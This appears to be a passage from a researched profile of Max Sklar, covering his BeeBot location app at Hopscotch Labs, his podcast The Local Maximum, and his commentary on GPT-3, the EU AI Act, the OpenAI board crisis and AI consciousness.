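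Sklar voiced concerns about Foursquare's direction in a June 2024 podcast episode, but the notes in Play Podcasts' episode list don't specify them. These later remarks are weak evidence of why he left two or three years earlier. By late 2025 Foursquare had closed the city guide app that had used Sklar's ratings, as Engadget reported, and kept only Swarm, its check-in app.

### Hopscotch Labs and BeeBot

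Crowley, Sklar and Alejandro Fragoso co-founded Hopscotch Labs, according to Malik's introduction to an interview with Crowley, *Future of AR is in Your Ears* (2024). Crowley and Sklar have each confirmed that they are co-founders on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products. The company dates from 2024. Early that year, Crowley was still calling BeeBot a project with "a couple of folks who worked at Foursquare", and it had about 50 testers, mostly in New York. From August to October, Hopscotch Labs took part in an accelerator programme for young companies, described in Betaworks' *AI Camp*.

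The team had first tried to revive Marsbot. In a part of Malik's interview that also appears in *Fwd*, Crowley explains that the old plan was much less useful to them as outsiders, because their access to Foursquare's data was very different from what it had been when they were employees. They used AI tools to build a "sequel" instead. It was still unreleased in September 2025, when Sklar's podcast returned after a nine-month break. The podcast's notes mentioned an internship program at Hopscotch Labs and listed BeeBot as coming "SOON".

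BeeBot launched in November 2025, for iPhones in the United States only. Like Marsbot for AirPods, it turns on when the user puts in headphones. An AI voice called DJ BeeBot then gives occasional updates on what is nearby. In a post quoted in Lowpass' *The future of AR sounds good*, Crowley described the app as a mixture of early Twitter, early Foursquare and a pedestrian version of the traffic app Waze.

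BeeBot needs the user's location and a few keywords describing their interests, and it can use their contacts to find friends. It combines these with place data from Foursquare and items from local newsletters. Users can also tell the DJ what they are doing, and BeeBot passes this on to friends and other users nearby. A change in the user's surroundings, such as a new neighbourhood or a friend close by, usually triggers a message.

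In a launch-day comment on Product Hunt, Sklar highlighted the tools behind the app, starting with its geofencing engine. As the user moves, the engine fetches and triggers nearby geofences, which the system selects on the fly. A one-night concert, unlike a coffee shop, needs a geofence that disappears the next morning. Selecting geofences as needed allows for this and also lets two people on the same corner hear about different things.

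Sklar also wrote that BeeBot uses language models to "augment" work such as categorising and tagging, which older machine learning would have done a decade ago. He did that kind of work for the 2014 system that chose Foursquare tips.

To tag a newsletter item about a free cumbia night in a park as "dancing" or "outdoor music", engineers using the older approach would typically collect labelled examples of each tag and train a model on them. A language model can apply the tags from a written instruction. This is especially useful if users choose their own keywords, because nobody can collect examples in advance for every interest a user might type in. The model can still get a tag wrong, and Sklar gave no error rate. The word "augment" suggests that older methods are still used for part of the work.

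### When to interrupt

Language models make it easier to work out what a newsletter item is about, but that still leaves the question of whether to interrupt someone's podcast with it. Crowley wrote on Product Hunt that the length, rhythm and frequency of the messages had been among the trickiest parts of the product. The team set BeeBot to speak only a few times a day because more would probably annoy people. It can interrupt music and podcasts, but not calls.

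A person who searches for a restaurant has asked for an answer and will put up with a mediocre one, but an unrequested message has to be worth more than what it interrupts. Suppose an irrelevant message annoys a listener three times as much as a relevant one pleases them. If *p* is the chance that the message is relevant, speaking is worthwhile only when *p* > 3 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 75 percent. This chance is also hard to estimate. A search app can count clicks, but an app that speaks can't easily tell whether someone who keeps walking loved the message or ignored it.

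Setting a high bar for when the app speaks makes it quieter but doesn't improve what it says. One App Store reviewer of *BeeBot for AirPods* complained of hearing a "usually useless" fact about a random local business about once a week, and called the app half-baked. This is only one review, but to avoid the problem it describes, the app also needs enough interesting things to say about wherever the user is, which is harder outside the middle of a big city.

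Hopscotch Labs was still changing the product in 2026. Release notes from around June list fewer steps and permission requests for new users, and an experiment with a "textbot-only mode". The first Marsbot also communicated by text message, ten years earlier. An advantage of text is that a person can read it after the podcast ends.

In July, Crowley told a group of student founders that the team had been cutting features that confused people, which he compared to weeding a garden. NYU Entrepreneurial Institute's *From Dodgeball to BeeBot* (2026) reports that the team was still working out how proactive BeeBot should be. Crowley said that an irrelevant update in the middle of a podcast quickly loses a user's trust, and that timing and relevance were still the hardest part. According to Luma's undated event listing *dev/ai/nyc*, Crowley will discuss the decisions behind BeeBot and where AI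 falls short in physical spaces.

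## The Local Maximum and the move into public discussion of AI

Sklar started The Local Maximum in 2018, the year Foursquare launched the ad attribution system he had developed. Unlike his student radio show, it drew on his working life. The first two episodes were about Bayesian inference.

### The name

A local maximum is a point higher than everything immediately around it. On a path whose heights are, in order, 2, 5, 3, 4, 9 and 6, a walker who starts at the 2 and only steps upward will stop at the 5. To reach the 9, the walker would first have to go down to the 3.

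Many machine learning programs adjust a model's weights slightly in whatever direction improves its score, and repeat until no small change helps. This works for ordinary logistic regression, which Sklar adapted for the venue ratings, because the score has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. With neural networks, the search can get stuck on a lower peak. Engineers can restart it from several random places, or let the program accept some steps that make the score worse.

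In The Local Maximum's *What is a local maximum?*, Sklar gives three reasons for liking the phrase: the concept matters in machine learning and software design, "local" suits his career in location data, and "maximum" contains "Max". On the podcast's about page, he applies the idea to people who have taken one strategy as far as it will go and need new ideas. In mathematics, however, a local maximum doesn't necessarily have a higher peak nearby.

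### Format and output

Play Podcasts lists 330 episodes of The Local Maximum, or about 260 hours of audio. Most episodes are between 38 and 56 minutes long. The latest is number 328, partly because the numbering starts at zero. Sklar recorded episode 134 on 30 August 2020 and episode 170 about 36 weeks later, or about one a week. At that pace, the podcast would have started in early February 2018. He kept up roughly the same pace for almost six years and reached episode 306 in December 2023.

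The podcast then slowed to 18 episodes in 2024, with a break from late August to late October, and Sklar released nothing between 2 December 2024 and 1 September 2025. In the notes for the September episode, he mentioned having less time and said he planned to handle the schedule differently. About nine months later, Play Podcasts listed no newer episodes.

The show has three main formats: Sklar alone, Sklar interviewing a guest, and Sklar talking with Aaron Bell. Of the 20 most recent episodes, nine are interviews, at least seven are conversations with Bell and two are solo. Bell, an aerospace engineer with a degree from MIT, works on networks for systems such as aircraft, where a late message can be dangerous. He sometimes interviews Sklar, as in an episode on Sklar's pamphlet *Relative Probability on Finite Outcome Spaces*.

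The podcast has a newsletter on Substack, which Reletter's *The Local Maximum* describes as the official one for both the show and Local Maximum Labs. Reletter counts 331 issues, all free. That nearly matches the number of episodes, so the newsletter mainly distributes the podcast and has few separate essays, if any. Its start date is unclear because the archive includes episodes from the show's early years, which Sklar may have imported later. At the end of a December 2023 episode, he was still sending supporters to a community on another platform, Locals, and didn't mention Substack.

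Sklar often trades appearances with other hosts. Mark Weiss interviewed him in April 2018 and later appeared on episode 58 of Sklar's podcast. In January 2024 Sklar reposted his appearance on Michael Callahan's *Where We Go Next*, which was about how technology affects the health of society. Two weeks later he released an interview with Callahan. Another host who had swapped interviews with him praised the range of Sklar's show in a note on GetPodcast, from intellectual property to quantum computing and possible fixes to the US Constitution.

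AI was only part of that range at first. On the about page, Sklar names automated cars and cryptocurrency networks as sources of big changes before he mentions AI. About a third of the 20 titles Podm8 lists from March to July 2023 concern AI, including one on GPT-4 and one called "Stop Making AI Boring". Three others are about rewriting the Constitution. From July to December 2024, all seven episodes dealt with AI in some way.

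### GPT-3 and the meaning of "understanding"

Sklar built a language model for the podcast long before ChatGPT. For episode 4, Bell sent him messages in a substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another. Sklar's program tried many substitutions and kept those that made the result look more like English, based on which letters tend to appear together. In English, "th" is common and "tq" almost never occurs, so a substitution that produces a lot of "tq" is probably wrong.

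He used that example to introduce GPT-3, OpenAI's new model, at the end of August 2020. GPT-3 worked with whole passages instead of letter pairs and had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *AI Breakthrough & Understanding "Understanding"*, Sklar said that a program can get vocabulary from a dictionary and grammar from rules, but a really good language model has to understand the world. In his example of looking out of a window, "I saw a building" and "I saw an idea" are both grammatical, but only the first makes much sense.

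The example doesn't quite prove the point. A program could choose "building" simply because people rarely write "saw an idea", even if it had no information about windows. New sentences are a better test because a model can't rely on how often people have written them and has to use something more general.

Sklar then asked what understanding a word involves. When he thought about a chair, he first pictured a single one, but he decided that understanding the word depends on how the concept connects to others: people sit on chairs, chairs are usually solid, and a stool may or may not count as one. Toddlers learn the word "book" by seeing several books, not from a formal definition, and somehow work out that a placemat with writing on it isn't one.

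If understanding is a matter of such connections, a language model could have a good deal of it without any physical experience. One objection is that a model trained on text learns connections between words, while a child also experiences the chair itself. Sklar asked whether GPT-3 was a "parlor trick" or real intelligence and said it was hard to tell.

Sklar tested GPT-3 himself, using a tool that was supposed to simplify text. He gave it his explanation of the podcast's name. The result was longer than the original, left out all three of his reasons, and ended in the middle of a sentence. It explained local maxima using the example of a person who has the best factory job in a small town but might do better elsewhere. Sklar was impressed by the analogy and suspected that GPT-3 had copied it from somewhere, though he wondered whether human brains also keep a store of analogies.

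Sklar was firmer in his view that most data was junk and that researchers should try to get more out of what they had. Around 2010, he recalled, people said that more data was all that mattered. He reasoned that people can learn what a cat is from about three examples, so a better algorithm ought to need less data too.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that making neural networks larger continues to improve them. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier network, and its size brought further benefits even though many people had expected diminishing returns. Gwern argues that large networks trained on enough data begin to generalise in ways that small ones don't. This reverses Sklar's argument, because the ability to learn a task from a few examples can itself come from training on a huge amount of text. Sklar had mentioned that GPT-3 could turn a verbal description into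 an equation after seeing a few examples, but he had not drawn that conclusion.

Later models have strengthened Gwern's case, but Sklar was still right that people need far less data, since no child reads nearly as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

Sklar also saw what a general model meant for his own field. At Foursquare he had built one model to judge whether a comment was positive and another to pick out noun phrases, each fitted to what people wrote in that app. He thought a single model for everyone would save time and money across the economy, but he was less sure who would pay for it. He doubted that lawyers and writers would use it much, which turned out to be wrong, and thought large technology companies were likelier customers.

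### Regulating mathematics

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI. Its definition of AI covered software that used any technique on an attached list, which included "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Read literally, the definition would have counted the simple arithmetic behind the venue scores in Sklar's 2012 slides as AI.

In *Bayesian Inference Regulations and Network Algorithms*, Sklar (2021) said he hated the idea of regulating mathematics or AI. He pointed out that even children do Bayesian estimation, and joked that he hoped the Commission wouldn't outlaw the visual cortex. He argued that a law separating permitted from forbidden mathematics would become so complicated that nobody could tell what it would forbid. He compared it to a British proposal on cryptography that, as he remembered it, would have made one academic's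 textbook illegal, though he couldn't find the source.

Sklar also said that the Commission was not trying to ban Bayesian estimation, and he found good ideas in the proposal. He thought engineers often should explain how a model reaches its decisions and let a person make the final decision. But he didn't want governments to impose this on everyone, because making a model explainable can make it less accurate. He didn't think this tradeoff had a clear answer. A self-driving car, for example, should have the best vision system available, which may be one that nobody can fully explain, but after a crash its makers need to find out what went wrong.

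The main reply to the objection about mathematics is that the proposal regulated its uses. In *AI regulation with Lofred Madzou*, a July 2021 podcast, Byford and Madzou describe the proposal as based on risk and centred on human rights. A Bayesian calculation could have almost no legal consequences when used to rank burrito restaurants but face strict requirements if an employer used it to rank job applicants. Fortune's *New European regulations require tech companies to prove A.I. is trustworthy* (2021) describes harms that worried people, including facial recognition that works badly on darker skin and résumé scanners that may be biased against anyone who isn't a white man. A biased scanner harms a rejected applicant just as much if it uses simple statistics, and a broad definition of AI keeps companies from escaping the rules by switching techniques.

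The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Legislators dropped the list of techniques, so the Act no longer mentions Bayesian estimation. It now defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Most software that learns from data probably still qualifies, but the heavier duties apply only to particular uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Sklar's complaint about the drafting was fair, and dropping the list largely answers it. His wider objection, that governments shouldn't impose even good engineering practice, doesn't depend on the definition.

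Some of his other concerns also look different beside the final text:

- **Social scoring.** Sklar hoped the law would prevent a system like China's, in which a government scores its citizens. The Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties, by companies as well as by governments.
- **Insurance.** He worried that regulators might keep insurers from using the most accurate model, which would raise prices. The Act treats AI that sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk. Insurers may use it, but they take on duties such as human oversight, and those cost money too.
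- **Doctored images.** He asked how anyone would catch a person who altered a photo and kept quiet about it. The Act requires the makers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. That helps with ordinary users, but someone determined to deceive can remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Most of its rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

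### OpenAI, mathematics and consciousness

By December 2023 Sklar was covering AI as industry news. OpenAI's board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned almost two weeks later, after nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. In *Spotify Shrinks, OpenAI Returns, and Household Robots Emerge*, Sklar said he had never seen anything like it.

Sklar read out a report that Altman had misled board members about one another's opinions while trying to remove one of them, Helen Toner. Sklar disliked this and said he had known middle managers who did the same. But he thought it minor compared with some of Steve Jobs's behaviour, and would gladly have replaced the industry's outright frauds with "slippery operators". He thought Altman, who had helped build the company, had earned the job.

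That is a reasonable way to judge an executive at an ordinary company, but OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit whose stated mission was to make AI benefit humanity, and it couldn't supervise Altman without reliable information from him. The employees' letter is also weak evidence of whether he had been honest. As Sklar noted, many employees were already wealthy on paper, and that wealth depended on the company surviving.

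According to one rumour, Q* had caused the crisis. Q* was an unreleased OpenAI system supposedly close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Sklar understood it to be a model for mathematics and called it "hardly" general intelligence. He had taken a course on automated deduction at NYU and knew that programs had been proving theorems for years. He said that searching through correct statements isn't enough for the hardest proofs, which also need planning, creativity and intuition. Language models might supply some of that.

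From this he predicted that AI would solve a string of problems that people couldn't, "probably very soon", although in mathematics he took that to mean 20 years. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, less than three years after the episode. Sklar was right about what AI would be able to do, but much too cautious about how soon. He had also hoped that a solution wouldn't break encryption. A proof doesn't do so by itself, since anyone designing an attack could already have assumed that the hypothesis was true.

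In the same episode, Sklar returned to a remark he had covered in episode 213, in February 2022. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested on Twitter that large neural networks might be slightly conscious. Sklar praised Sutskever's work but called the remark "ridiculous" and suggested it might have been hype, without giving an argument against it.

Sklar could have used an argument from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, which has a chapter on mimicry. A system trained to imitate human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, so its talk is poor evidence of them. But this only removes one reason for believing that a model is conscious. To rule the possibility out, Sklar would need a theory of what consciousness requires, and the book discusses several competing ones. Global workspace theories, for example, require information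 to become available to many parts of a system at once, which a machine might achieve. The word "ridiculous" is too confident when the theories disagree.

Sklar knew the subject better when he described a talk he had attended that evening by Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones, historians of data science and former guests. Someone had asked whether people would come to treat AI models as the truth. Wiggins answered that the people who build models know how many subjective decisions go into them. Sklar agreed, adding that outsiders often see a magic box. He had made many such decisions himself, including picking the weights in Foursquare's trend signal by hand.

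### The singularity and catastrophic risk

The 2024 episodes are harder to use as evidence of what Sklar thinks. In the notes for "AI Intensified", from February, he asks "Will we be replaced by AI?" but doesn't answer. The episode's topics were AI video, the growing amount of text a model can take in at once, and Google's trouble with image generation in its Gemini model. Several later episodes were interviews with founders of AI companies, whose optimism or worry isn't necessarily Sklar's.

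In August 2024 Sklar and Bell spent two episodes on Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045, when people merge with far more capable machines. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps build the next. According to the episode notes on Play Podcasts, they also discussed nanotechnology, "longevity escape velocity" (medicine adding more than a year of life expectancy each year) and "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible). It is unclear from the notes whether Sklar or Bell accepted Kurzweil's forecasts.

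The sources found for this report contain no stated view from Sklar on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) or on the chance of an AI catastrophe. His closest remarks are in the episodes on the EU and OpenAI. In the EU episode, he said that talk of dangerous AI often refers to statistical decision-making, not to the Terminator or a shelf-stocking robot that decides to kill everyone. He was explaining the regulators' concerns, not estimating the risk. In the OpenAI episode, he read out a report that OpenAI researchers had warned of a threat to humanity, placed it in a "bubble" of speculation about the boardroom crisis, and moved on.

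He probably went further in March 2023, in an episode that Podm8 lists as "Pascal's Mugging, Doomsday Clocks, and the AGI Debate". Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about whether a tiny chance of an enormous loss should outweigh everything else. Some critics say arguments for AI risk rely on this kind of reasoning, while many people who worry about AI reply that the chance isn't tiny. Sklar's own position isn't clear from the title.
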